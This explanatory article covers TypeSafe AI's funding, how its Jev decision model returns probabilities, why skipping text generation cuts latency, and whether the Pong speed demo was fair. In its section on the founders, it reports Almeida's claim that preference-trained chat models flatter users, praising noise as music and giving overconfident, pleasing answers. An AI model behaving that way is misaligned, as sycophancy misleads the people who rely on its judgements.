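# TypeSafe AI's $40 Million Seed Round and the Pong Test of Its Jev Model

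## What did TypeSafe announce in September 2026?

TypeSafe AI is a San Francisco company that builds AI models for use inside other software. It came out of stealth on 15 September 2026, after about two years of working without publicity. It announced a $40 million seed round led by the venture capital firm DCVC, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that week. A seed round is a young company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. The same day, TypeSafe opened early access to its first model, Jev, and began admitting developers from a waiting list.

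Jev reads text like the AI systems most people have used, but it doesn't write any. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce an answer one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. Their makers train them further to follow instructions and converse, which makes them chat models. A developer sends Jev some material, a question and the permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe calls this a "System One model". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision model", a plainer name that also fits the rival products that soon followed.

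Much of the interest in Jev came from its latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida (2026) put it at 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading LLMs, which have to write their answers out.

### The seed round

TypeSafe announced the $40 million in September, but investors may have paid it earlier. Neither DCVC's pages nor TypeSafe's give a closing date, though they suggest that TypeSafe already had backing before then. TypeSafe AI's *Product Engineer*, an undated job advert, told applicants that the team had been building its models since mid-2024 and had "backing from top-tier investors". DCVC's jobs board for its portfolio companies describes TypeSafe's systems as automating tasks and decisions, and doesn't mention Jev. The description seems to date from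 before the launch, though it may simply not have been updated.

The founders started the company in 2024 and had a trained model running as a public service by September 2026. Besides selling shares, they had help from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which chose TypeSafe in 2024 for an accelerator programme. The programme took 80 startups from more than 4,700 applicants and offered each up to $1 million in computing credits. Credits can't be used for salaries, so the company probably received some or all of the $40 million before the launch and held back the news until it had a product to show with it.

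DCVC is the only seed investor that can be named with confidence. In October the company announced a second round of $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) lists "existing investor DCVC" beside the newcomers Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. It names no other earlier backer, but that doesn't rule out others in the seed round, and the job advert mentioned investors in the plural.

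### One request and its reply

A request to Jev has two parts. The state is the material to judge: an email, a customer's record, a log, any text or structured data. The questions come with it, and at launch each had to be one of three types. A Choice asks which of several listed options fits, and the developer may list up to 255. A Score asks where something falls on a scale whose levels the developer has described in words. A Noul asks whether a statement is true. The odd name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for a single yes-or-no event, as Almeida confirmed to readers of the forum Hacker News. (A later version, Jev 1.14, added a fourth type, Box, which locates a target in an image.)

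*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models of this kind, gives the same scheme in symbols. The input is a pair (*s*, *Q*), where *s* is the state and *Q* is a set of questions. The output for a Noul is p(yes), a number between 0 and 1. The output for a Choice is a probability for each option, and the output for a Score is a probability for each level. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1.

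TypeSafe's own introductory example shows what this looks like in use. The unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces it. The state is a message from a customer who has tried for three days to connect an account with the payment company Stripe, keeps failing, is losing sales and wants help as soon as possible. One request puts three questions about that message:

| Type | Question | Permitted answers | Reply |
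|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which team should handle this? | technical, billing, sales | technical 0.840, billing 0.159, sales 0.001; confidence 0.596 |
| Score | How frustrated is the customer? | 0 calm, 1 unhappy but polite, 2 furious | 1.035; confidence 0.842 |
| Noul | Does the message convey urgency? | true or false | 0.999 |

The Choice shows that the technical team is by far the most likely destination, and the Noul shows that the message is almost certainly urgent. The Score is the average of the levels, each weighted by its probability. A Score of 1.035 means that nearly all the probability is on level 1, with slightly more of the remainder on "furious" than on "calm".

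The separate "confidence" figures measure how concentrated the probabilities are, but a newcomer can easily mistake them for the chance that the answer is right. In the Choice above, the leading option has a probability of 0.840, but the confidence is only 0.596. TypeSafe probably uses a standard measure of concentration, or something similar: one minus the ratio of the distribution's entropy (its spread) to the maximum possible entropy. That measure gives 0.594 for the rounded probabilities in the table. A developer who sets a threshold has to know whether it applies to the probability or the confidence.

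Ordinary code decides what happens next. A program might send the ticket to the technical team if that option's probability exceeds 0.8, and otherwise send it to a person. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI uses Jev to screen blog comments, with a rule that acts when the probability of spam is above 0.8. Allie Laabs of TypeSafe gives refunds as an example with more at stake. Jev estimates only whether the customer is asking for a refund, while the application's code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the limit on the amount.

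Such thresholds are useful only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be right. Calibration is TypeSafe's stated goal in training Jev.

Jev evaluates all the questions in a request in parallel, and no answer influences another. According to Willison, a request with many questions should therefore take about as long as a request with one. However, overlapping questions can get inconsistent answers, which the developer then has to handle in code.

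Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on an independent site, compares how Jev and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the same support ticket, from a customer whose payouts kept bouncing and who had contractors to pay by Friday. Both models assigned the ticket to billing, judged that it needed a same-day reply, rated the customer "frustrated" and found no request for a refund. Gemini gave its answers in a bulleted list with short reasons. Jev returned 0.97 for billing, 0.89 for the same-day reply, 0.66 for "frustrated" and 0.07 for a refund request.

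On this ticket, Jev and Gemini made the same decisions, but Jev's reply also included a measure of uncertainty. For example, its Score averaged 2.34 on a scale where "frustrated" is level 2 and "angry" is level 3, which is possible only if practically all of the remaining 0.34 probability was on "angry". A manager might well want to know that there was a one-in-three chance the customer was angry, which the word "frustrated" in Gemini's list did not convey. However, Jev's reply lacked the reasons that Gemini's included.

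Almeida wrote in the launch post that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot send a ticket to a team that is not on the list, or return a paragraph where the program needs a number. It can still choose the wrong team. Exame's reporter invented an example of this, perhaps by accident. A customer complains that a shop has charged a card twice, and the imagined reply gives 0.85 to the technical team and 0.08 to billing. The reply is in a valid format, but most support managers would have sent the case to billing.

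### The founders and their case against chat training

Almeida, the chief executive, founded TypeSafe with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the notes to a conference talk, Gafni, the chief technology officer, had built commercial AI systems and founded Ravel, which applied AI to DNA sequencing. Sheng, the chief operating officer, had been a research engineer at Meta and its AI laboratory, FAIR, where she worked on the News Feed and other projects.

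Almeida worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he helped develop InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions, and the method behind it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Exame notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits him with foundational work on both. Some descriptions go further. The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* says he invented RLHF, and Almeida wrote of "co-inventing ChatGPT" in his launch message on X, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026).

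TypeSafe's pitch is based on Almeida's criticism of this earlier work. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. The method turned programs that only continued a text into usable chatbots. But people tend to prefer answers that are fluent, confident and pleasant, so Almeida thinks the models learned to make up something plausible rather than disappoint the user. One of his examples is a person who sent ChatGPT a recording of farting noises, asked what it thought of the music, and got praise for the composition.

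In 虎嗅网's October interview *对话Jev创始人* (2026), he said that training on preference pushes a model towards the answer people most want to hear, and the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives stop reflecting how likely each is to be correct. On its home page, TypeSafe AI lists the results as "mode dropping, overconfidence, and lack of reliability" (mode dropping is the loss of all but a few favoured answers) and concludes that LLMs need people to watch over them.

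This matters less in a conversation, where a person reads the output and can object, than in automation, where nobody is reading. Almeida says a model may do a task correctly 95% of the time and still be unable to automate it if its output doesn't show which cases are in the other 5%. Somebody then has to check every case, which cancels the savings from automation.

He also criticizes the main alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks each answer during training. This works for mathematical proofs or code that has to pass tests, but no program can check whether a complaint should go to billing or the technical team, and much of the work companies want to automate is like this. TypeSafe instead uses its own method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), which is supposed to reward a model for giving probabilities that match how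 often it is right.

Almeida is right that software handles a number more easily than a paragraph, but the launch post overstates this advantage. Chat models could already partly solve the problem with structured output, a setting that forces their text into a fixed format. The Understanding AI writer had used this setting to screen comments with Gemini 3 Flash, and switched to Jev because it was faster and cheaper and made uncertain cases easier to handle.

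The rest of the announcement concerns training, and outsiders can check it only by Jev's results. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, its training data or the reward that RLCD uses, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. The company maintains that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM", but Willison treats it as a variant of an LLM, and other observers suspect that it is built on an openly available one. Even if Jev's probabilities prove to be good, that alone will not show that RLCD made them good or that RLHF held chat models back. Almeida was more modest in the October interview than at the launch, and conceded that Jev's calibration and reliability still had clear room for improvement.

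### The names

Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient use of coal would lead people to burn more of it (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). The business plan follows the same reasoning. Almeida expects that once a single judgement costs almost nothing, developers will add dozens of small checks around each larger step of a program and examine company data that was previously too expensive to go through.

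"System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), an early test of the model on public datasets, draws the same connection. In keeping with the name, TypeSafe presents Jev as the part of a system that makes the many quick decisions around an LLM that reasons through hard problems, not as a substitute for that LLM.

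### The first two weeks

Demand was higher than nearly everyone expected. Within a week, more than 100,000 people had joined TypeSafe's server on the chat service Discord, and about 2,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used the model. The Pong test took place during this rush.

- **15 September:** TypeSafe announces the seed round and opens early access to Jev. The launch post carries the date of the 14th, but Almeida's message on X and most later accounts give the 15th.
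- **17 September:** An engineer at another company records Jev and three chat models playing the video game Pong. Jev answers 11 to 15 times faster.
- **18 September:** Exame publishes its report on Almeida, the $40 million and DCVC's part in it.
- **20 September:** TypeSafe opens sign-ups to everyone. The Indian Express dates this to the 21st, perhaps because of the time difference between California and India.
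- **22 September:** The company pauses new sign-ups, citing "an immense swell of demand".
- **27 September:** Sign-ups resume.

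## Why can a model that writes no text answer sooner?

A chat model first reads the input, which is quick, and then writes an answer, which usually takes much longer. Jev returns probabilities and no text, so it can skip most of the writing stage.

### Reading and writing

Software first splits the input into tokens. The whole input is available from the start, so the hardware can process thousands of tokens in parallel, in one pass through the model's layers. This step, called prefill, produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary (often more than 100,000) as a candidate for the first token of the answer. The model also keeps its intermediate results in memory, so it doesn't have to process the input again.

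Writing can't run in parallel like this, because each token depends on the ones before it. The model picks the first token, adds it to the input and makes another pass to score the candidates for the second. A 200-token answer takes about 200 sequential passes, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one.

*JevSpawn* (2026), a study of AI agents that both choose from listed actions and write text, measured how fast the hardware read and wrote tokens. With eight requests running at once, it read 29,000 to 33,000 tokens a second but wrote only 630 to 660. Each request waited about 12 milliseconds for each new token. In that time the hardware could have read 350 to 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

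A simple formula gives the approximate latency of a request:

latency = network + queue + reading + (output tokens × time per token)

"Network" is the time the data spends travelling between the user and the service, and "queue" is the wait for a free machine. Suppose that these take 40 and 10 milliseconds, that the model needs 50 milliseconds to read the input, and that it writes one token every 12 milliseconds. These numbers are only illustrative, though the last one matches the *JevSpawn* measurement. The same model on the same hardware would then take:

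| Reply | Output tokens | Time spent writing | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with reasons | 500 | 6,000 ms | 6,100 ms |
| Short structured output | 20 | 240 ms | 340 ms |
| No written output | 0 | 0 ms | 100 ms |

This imaginary model is 61 times faster when it writes no text than when it writes the long answer, but only 3.4 times faster than when it writes the short one. The speedup claimed for a decision model therefore depends heavily on how much text the other model wrote.

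That amount is hard to guess from the visible answer because many chat models first write hidden reasoning tokens, which also take time. In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) gave chat models 2,250 questions that each asked for one option from a list. On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max each wrote one token per question, Claude Opus 5 wrote 510, and GPT-5 wrote 1,212.

The other terms in the formula still apply when a model writes nothing. Almeida noted in the launch post that TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its service is based. For a customer in Europe, the network would probably add 100 milliseconds or more. Reading also takes longer as the input grows. In *JevSpawn*, the hardware took 0.26 to 0.49 seconds to evaluate a batch of eight choices when the agent's history was short, and up to 2.56 seconds when it was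 long.

### How to get a decision from one pass

TypeSafe hasn't published its method, but the methods behind several open systems are public. Most of these systems start from an ordinary LLM and use the scores it has computed by the end of the reading stage, a technique called label-probability readout.

Cheng and colleagues' this-that-model-1.0 is one example. The software gives each option a label exactly one token long, such as A, B or C. For longer lists it has a table of 255 labels, which is also the number of options that Jev allows. It arranges the prompt so that each question ends where the answer would begin, and runs the model once. It then looks up the permitted labels' scores there, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and rescales those scores to add up to 1.

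If the labels have scores *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the probability of option *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

This function is called the softmax. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Here it is applied to a support ticket with three possible destinations and invented scores:

| Option | Label | Score *z* | exp(*z*) | Probability |
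|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.75 |
| Billing | B | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.19 |
| Sales | C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 26.69 | 1.00 |

The program receives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 and can act on them straight away, without the model writing even the letter A. The calculation includes only the listed options, so no reply can fall outside them.

*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) used the same calculation on radiology questions. One question had four types of MRI scan as options, and the model's most likely next tokens included words such as "The". After the researchers dropped everything except the four option letters and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, T2 had a probability of 0.81, FLAIR 0.18, T1 0.01 and T1c 0.00.

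Dropping the other candidates can hide a fault. If the labels A, B and C together had only 1% of the model's probability before rescaling, the model was about to write something else, but the rescaled numbers would look as normal as if the share had been 96%. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore check this share, which they call the answer mass, before they trust a result. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the answers looked plausible, but the answer mass was 0.000 because the prompt stopped just before an expected marker.

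The AnyJev tests also showed that reversing a list of 20 options changed the chosen answer on about a third of the items, averaged over 11 models. The researchers correct for this by running the model once for each rotation of the list, so that every option appears in every position, and averaging the results. A question with 18 options then takes 18 passes, though a rule for stopping early reduced this to about 11 in one test. A single pass is faster partly because it does not correct for bias from the order of the options.

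A single pass can be very fast when the model is small and runs locally. With 1.88 billion parameters, this-that-model-1.0 made a decision in 30.9 milliseconds on a laptop's graphics chip, or about 32 decisions a second. That is less than half of the 70 milliseconds at the bottom of TypeSafe's stated range for Jev. However, the laptop test involved no network delay and no requests from other customers, and TypeSafe says that Jev is not a small model. *General Decision Models* (2026) states that the latency of this kind of readout depends only on the underlying model and the length of the input, so a large model reading a long document can still be slow.

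### How several questions share one reading

A program often needs answers to several questions about the same material. If the state is 2,000 tokens long and there are ten questions of 50 tokens each, a model that takes the questions separately reads 20,500 tokens, while one that reads the state once and then all ten questions reads only 2,500.

In this-that-model-1.0, all the questions are in one prompt, and each has its own position where the software reads the answer. At every answer position, the model has access to all the questions but none of the answers, because it never writes them into the prompt. *Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding* (2026) applies the idea to speech recordings but isolates the questions from each other. The model processes the shared material once and stores the result. The software then places the questions side by side after it, with a mask that stops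 each question from drawing on the others, and numbers each question's tokens as if the question came directly after the shared material. If *C*(*n*) is the compute needed to process *n* tokens, *P* is the length of the shared material and *L*ⱼ is the length of question *j*, the total is about *C*(*P*) plus the sum of the *C*(*L*ⱼ). Without sharing, the model would have to process the same *P* tokens again for every question.

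Storing the model's work can also reduce its reading when a company asks the same questions about many different texts. Cheng and colleagues can put the questions first and store the model's work on them. For 1,000 tickets and 500 tokens of questions, this avoids reading 499,500 tokens.

Visual Jev, a system that answers questions about images, saves time by reading each image once and sharing the result across questions. Guanxu Yu and Yuhang Yao built it on the open model Qwen3-VL, and despite its name, it isn't a TypeSafe product. With 32 questions per image, it was 8.9 times faster per question than answering them one at a time, according to the figures in *Typed Decision Models*. Sharing made it 3.4 times faster than a batch in which the model read the image again for each question, so batching alone accounts for a factor of about 2.6. The shared version had higher peak memory use and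 was slower when there was only one question.

*Shared Context Candidate Scoring with Jointly Adapted Readout Networks* (2026) found a similar pattern with text. It compared a system that shares the reading with a 27-billion-parameter baseline, using a 256-token document and eight options per question. The median times were:

| Questions | Baseline | Shared reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 ms | 246 ms |
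| 10 | 1,008 ms | 399 ms |
| 50 | 4,686 ms | 1,380 ms |

The shared system was slower on one question but 3.4 times faster on fifty. When it had already processed a 4,096-token document for an earlier request, the time to answer one question about that document fell from 906 to 86 milliseconds. Chat services can also store their work on a repeated input, so this advantage isn't unique to decision models.

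Some evidence suggests that Jev shares its reading in this way. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a contract and 17 statements, and asked whether the contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They requested the label for a single statement in one condition and the labels for all 17 in another, keeping the contract and the list of statements the same.

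| Model | Median for 1 label | Median for 17 labels | Extra time per added label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.15 s | 1.22 s | about 4 ms |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.99 s | 1.86 s | about 54 ms |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.10 s | 1.78 s | about 43 ms |

The formula predicts this, because the two chat models had to write out every additional label and Jev didn't. But when there was only one label to write, both chat models were slightly faster than Jev.

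The researchers measured these times from their own computer, so the times include the network, the queue and everything else between the user and the model. These overheads could obscure a difference as small as 0.07 seconds. They may also explain why Jev took more than a second for one label when TypeSafe gives 500 milliseconds as the top of its range. The contracts were long, and the requests may have travelled a long way to California, but the study didn't time these parts separately.

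### A single written token costs almost nothing

If a chat model's answer is only one token long, skipping it saves very little time. By the end of the reading stage, the model has already scored the candidates for the first token and only has to pick the highest. So the last term of the formula should strictly be (output tokens − 1) × time per token whenever the model writes anything.

Zhou, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *From Text Decisions to Pixels*, tested this with PixelJev, their system for decisions about images. They took one open model, Qwen3.5-2B, and got answers from it in three ways. They read the probabilities of the option letters directly, made the model write exactly one token from the permitted letters, or told it to reply with a letter and let it write normally. The tasks were to name the breed of a cat or dog and to answer school science questions. For each task they timed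 64 images, three times per method, and got these means for the model without further training:

| Task | Probabilities read directly | One permitted token | Normal writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 128 ms | 132 ms | 170 ms |
| Science questions | 95 ms | 99 ms | 136 ms |

Normal writing took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as direct reading, while writing one permitted token took only 1.03 or 1.04 times as long. Training the model further on image labels hardly changed these ratios.

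When the model wrote normally, it produced about two tokens, which would usually be the letter and a marker that ends the reply. This added 41 or 42 milliseconds in all four comparisons (two tasks, each with and without further training), although the science questions took about a quarter less time overall. This fits the formula well, since one more pass should take about the same time whatever the model has just read. The researchers measured these times on a shared test machine whose software they had not tuned for speed, and a commercial service would probably take much less time per token.

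Zhou and colleagues conclude that direct reading saves the work of writing and ending a reply, but not the work of making the decision. In their checks, the one-token method produced exactly the same scores for the options as direct reading. A developer who runs an open LLM with reasoning switched off and a one-token limit should therefore get nearly all the speed that comes from writing no text.

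This is often harder with a commercial chat model. A developer can ask for a one-letter reply, but the model may still reason first, and the letter may come without useful probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated seven political science studies with Jev and chat models, notes that closed services report only some token probabilities or withhold them, and that Anthropic reports none. Where the probabilities are missing, the software has no scores to rescale.

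A remote service can be slow to return even a one-token reply. Qwen3.8 Max averaged one written token per question in Cheng and colleagues' large test, and its median time was about a second per question in their smaller test of 68 questions. If its replies were equally short in the smaller test, nearly all of that second was spent on network delay, queueing and processing the input. A service with shorter delays at these stages can answer sooner than another even when neither writes more than a letter, and this may account for part of Jev's advantage.

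The tokens that a chat model writes before its answer can help it work out an intermediate result and use it in the next step. On multi-step arithmetic, this-that-model-1.0 scored 0.560, while the chat models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to this-that-model-1.0's single pass, which can't carry intermediate results through the calculation.

### What TypeSafe has disclosed about Jev

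In the launch post, Almeida credited Jev to a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" and the training method RLCD. According to the post, Jev generates "all outputs in a single query". For questions with very many options, TypeSafe says Jev first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice among them. That should take longer than a simple choice, but *Typed Decision Models* found no study that had tested this.

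An LLM's sampler picks each token from the model's scores. The parallel sampler TypeSafe describes could be a substantial invention, or it could simply read the scores at all the answer positions at once, as the open systems do. The company has not said how many parameters Jev has or what hardware it runs on.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is more specific, saying that TypeSafe reports an encoder with bidirectional attention, which lets every token draw on the tokens both before and after it. Such a model would suit the job because it would be good at reading and would not need to write. But this is hard to reconcile with *Typed Decision Models*, which examined TypeSafe's announcement and documentation and lists the architecture as not public. The claim is best treated as a guess until TypeSafe confirms it.

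RLCD probably has little direct effect on speed. Training changes the values of a model's parameters, but those values don't affect how long a pass through the model takes. Better training could help indirectly, by letting a smaller model do the work of a larger one or by making written reasoning less necessary. The direct causes of Jev's low latency must be the model's size and design, the hardware and software that run it, and the fact that it writes no text.

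Jev's speed is also only weak evidence that its architecture is new. The open systems get decisions from ordinary LLMs in one pass, and some process the input once to answer many questions. An outsider who sees only Jev's response times can't tell whether TypeSafe has built something different or runs a similar method very efficiently.

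## What did the Pong test measure, and was it a fair comparison?

On 17 September 2026, two days after Jev's release, Matthew O'Riordan recorded Jev and three chat models playing Pong, a video game in which each player slides a paddle up and down to keep a bouncing ball from getting past. O'Riordan is the co-founder and chief executive of Ably. The company sells infrastructure for chat, live dashboards and other software that has to update instantly, according to AI Engineer's *Ably*.

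Jev took 227 milliseconds on average to choose a move, and the chat models took between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. These figures are a reasonable measure of how long four commercial services took to answer one simple question that day. Readers can infer very little from them about how well any of the models could play Pong, and can't tell how much of Jev's speed advantage came from writing no text.

### How the game worked

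O'Riordan's program sent each model the same description of the game in numbers, not an image of the screen. The description included the point where the ball would arrive, and the model had to choose up, down or stay.

Working out the arrival point is the hardest part of Pong, because a player has to extend the ball's path and allow for bounces. Suppose the ball is at position (*x*, *y*) and moves *v*ₓ units across and *v*ᵧ units down at each step, and the paddle is in column *X*. The ball reaches that column after *t* = (*X* − *x*) / *v*ₓ steps. Its height, measured from the top, is then

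*y* + *v*ᵧ × *t*

with the path folded back wherever it would cross a wall. For example, take a court 100 units high and a ball 80 units from the paddle, at height 30, moving 4 across and 5 down. It arrives after 20 steps. Without walls it would be at 130, but it bounces off the wall at 100 and comes back to 70. In O'Riordan's test the program supplied this result, so the model only had to compare it with the paddle's position.

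The program applied each answer, advanced the ball by one step and queried the model again. The ball stood still between answers, so a slow model made the game take longer but didn't lose points for being slow.

O'Riordan used these settings:

| Setting | What it did |
|---|---|
| Vercel's iad1 region | Sent the requests from a data centre in the Washington, D.C., area |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | Passed the requests to all four models through one intermediary service |
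| Structured output | Made the chat models give their move in a fixed format |
| Temperature zero | Made the chat models pick their highest-scoring token each time, which removes most of the randomness |
| Reasoning off | Stopped the chat models from writing hidden reasoning first |
| No retries | Kept the program from repeating a failed request, which would have inflated the latency |

These are sensible choices, and turning reasoning off helped the chat models a lot. The location may have put Jev at a slight disadvantage. TypeSafe bases its service on the US West Coast, so unless it also had machines in the East, each request crossed the continent and back. That usually takes 60 to 80 milliseconds, which would be a quarter to a third of Jev's average.

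The requests may have taken different routes even though they shared a gateway. According to the documentation of TanStack, a collection of open-source programming libraries, requests for Jev go to a separate address, labelled "evaluation-model", on Vercel's gateway. The software behind that address may add more or less delay than the software that handles chat models.

### The results

| Model | Mean latency | Compared with Jev | Decisions in 12 seconds | Decisions the mean predicts |
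|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 227 ms | 1 | 47 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.2 s | 14.1 times as long | 3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 s | 11.0 times as long | 2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5 s | 15.4 times as long | 2 | 3.4 |

The claim that Jev was 11 to 15 times faster comes from the third column. Jev's p95 latency, which 95% of its requests stayed under, was 400 milliseconds. Even a 400-millisecond answer would have come 6 to 9 times sooner than a chat model's average answer.

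Jev's average is well within the 70 to 500 milliseconds that TypeSafe advertises, but its lead over chat models is much smaller than advertised. In the launch post, Almeida called Jev "two orders of magnitude faster" than existing LLMs, or about 100 times faster. In the Pong test it was a little over 10 times faster, probably mostly because O'Riordan had switched off the chat models' reasoning, which can account for nearly all of their latency when it is on.

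### Why the counts fall short of the averages

The last two columns of the table don't match, though for Jev the difference is small. Jev made 47 decisions in 12 seconds, or one every 255 milliseconds, which is 28 milliseconds longer than its mean latency. Between answers, the program had to update the game and prepare the next request, which could easily take 28 milliseconds.

The same overhead would make almost no difference to the chat models, yet two of them fell further short. Gemini's count is consistent with its 3.2 seconds per answer, which allows three answers in 12 seconds. But Haiku, with a reported mean of 2.5 seconds, should have finished four answers and finished only two. If its third answer wasn't ready after 12 seconds, the first three must have averaged more than 4 seconds each. GPT-5.6 Sol's first three must also have averaged more than 4 seconds, compared with a reported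 mean of 3.5.

The most likely explanation is that the means and the counts come from different stretches of play. The chat models chose the correct move 95% to 100% of the time, but a model that makes only two or three decisions can't score 95%. That takes at least 19 answers, since 18 correct out of 19 is 94.7%, which rounds to 95%. At the chat models' average speeds, 19 answers take 48 to 67 seconds. The statistics therefore seem to cover 48 seconds or more of play for at least one model, while the counts cover 12 seconds.

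If those were the first 12 seconds, startup delays might explain some of the slow answers. The first request to a service often takes longer because it has to open a connection, and some services also have to prepare a new output format. This is only a guess, but whatever the cause, the mean latencies are better figures to quote because the counts overstate Jev's lead. Forty-seven decisions against two is a ratio of more than 23, about twice the ratio of Haiku's mean latency to Jev's.

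### What took the chat models so long?

With reasoning off, a chat model only had to write a move in a fixed format. That takes perhaps 10 to 20 tokens, or at most about a quarter of a second at the speed *JevSpawn* measured. To take 2.5 to 3.5 seconds at that speed, the models would have had to write 200 to 300 tokens per move.

They may have done so if the format also allowed an explanation, or the commercial services may generate text more slowly than the hardware in *JevSpawn*. Otherwise, other parts of latency, including any preparation for structured output, must have taken up most of the time.

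Other measurements suggest that these chat models, or closely related ones, can answer faster. *5 LLM APIs Tested for Latency* (Kunal, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 returned its first token in 597 milliseconds on a medium-length prompt. In the contract test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna returned a single label in about a second. A first token is not a complete answer, and neither model in the contract test played Pong. Still, it is odd that a chat model took three times as long to read a few numbers and move a paddle as related models took to label a contract.

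The Pong test can't settle this because Jev and the chat models differ in size, training, hardware, the number of customers waiting and whether they write text. When Zhou and colleagues varied only the writing, producing a short reply took just 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as writing none. A longer structured reply would increase that ratio, but the reply would have to be very long for the ratio to reach 11 or 15.

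The source of the delay may not matter to a developer choosing a service, because users wait for all of it. But the source matters a lot to anyone who takes the test as evidence for TypeSafe's architecture, because a busy server or a slow gateway would produce the same gap.

### A game that waited for its players

Under O'Riordan's rules, the ball stopped until the model answered, so a slow model was at no disadvantage. Latency affected how fast the ball appeared to move, but not where the paddle was when the ball arrived. Even so, most people who see a fast model and a slow model play Pong will assume that the slow one is losing.

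In a live game, the ball would keep moving while a model worked out its answer. If the ball took two seconds to cross the court, Jev could answer eight times during the crossing, and none of the chat models could answer even once. But Jev takes 227 milliseconds to answer, which is almost 14 frames on a screen that redraws 60 times a second, so its answers would always be based on a slightly old picture of the game.

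Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, describe this problem with two measures. If a program observes the game at time *t*ᵒ, receives the response at *t*ʳ and applies the action at *t*ᵃ, then

response latency = *t*ʳ − *t*ᵒ

action age = *t*ᵃ − *t*ᵒ

Action age can be longer because a response may have to wait for the game's next tick, the moment when the game updates. In one recorded game of Snake, turning left was safe when the program observed the game at tick 201. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the game updated every 667, so the snake moved down before the turn took effect. The snake then turned left into an obstacle and died at tick 203.

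This couldn't happen in the Pong test, where every action applied to exactly the position the model had received. With a live clock, the choice of moves would also have caused problems. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, the last action stays in force until a new one arrives. Under that rule, a Pong paddle would keep moving up until the model answered "stay". At 50 units a second, it would move about 11 units during an average Jev response and 160 units during an average Gemini response, more than the height of the 100-unit court in the earlier example.

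The test would have demanded less speed if it had asked the model a different question. The ball's arrival point doesn't change while it is crossing the court, so a program could ask the model for the paddle's target height and let ordinary code move it there. That takes one answer per crossing instead of one per step. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in a game where the player flaps a bird's wings to get through gaps between pipes. Models could plan several flaps in advance, and their scores held up relatively well when the clock ran moderately faster. The researchers suspect advance planning was the reason but did not test it separately.

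### The right move was easy to find

Given the ball's arrival point, one line of code can play perfectly by moving the paddle up if the ball will arrive above it, down if below, and otherwise keeping it still. A computer can apply this rule in well under a microsecond. The chat models' 95% to 100% accuracy therefore shows that they could follow the game's description and compare two numbers, which was not in doubt.

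The published results give no matching figure for Jev, and the answer is less obvious in its case. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) points out that TypeSafe's documentation says the model can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* cites TypeSafe as saying that Jev is less accurate on questions that take several steps and when the state contains irrelevant material. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that when a developer had Jev play the game, the chat model Claude Opus 5 adjusted the text Jev received, using words instead of numbers and drawing on notes from TypeSafe.

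A latency figure is of little use without an accuracy figure. A program that picked moves at random would be faster than any of the four models but correct only about a third of the time. Jev may well have got every move right, since comparing two positions is easier than arithmetic, but a reader can't assume that it did.

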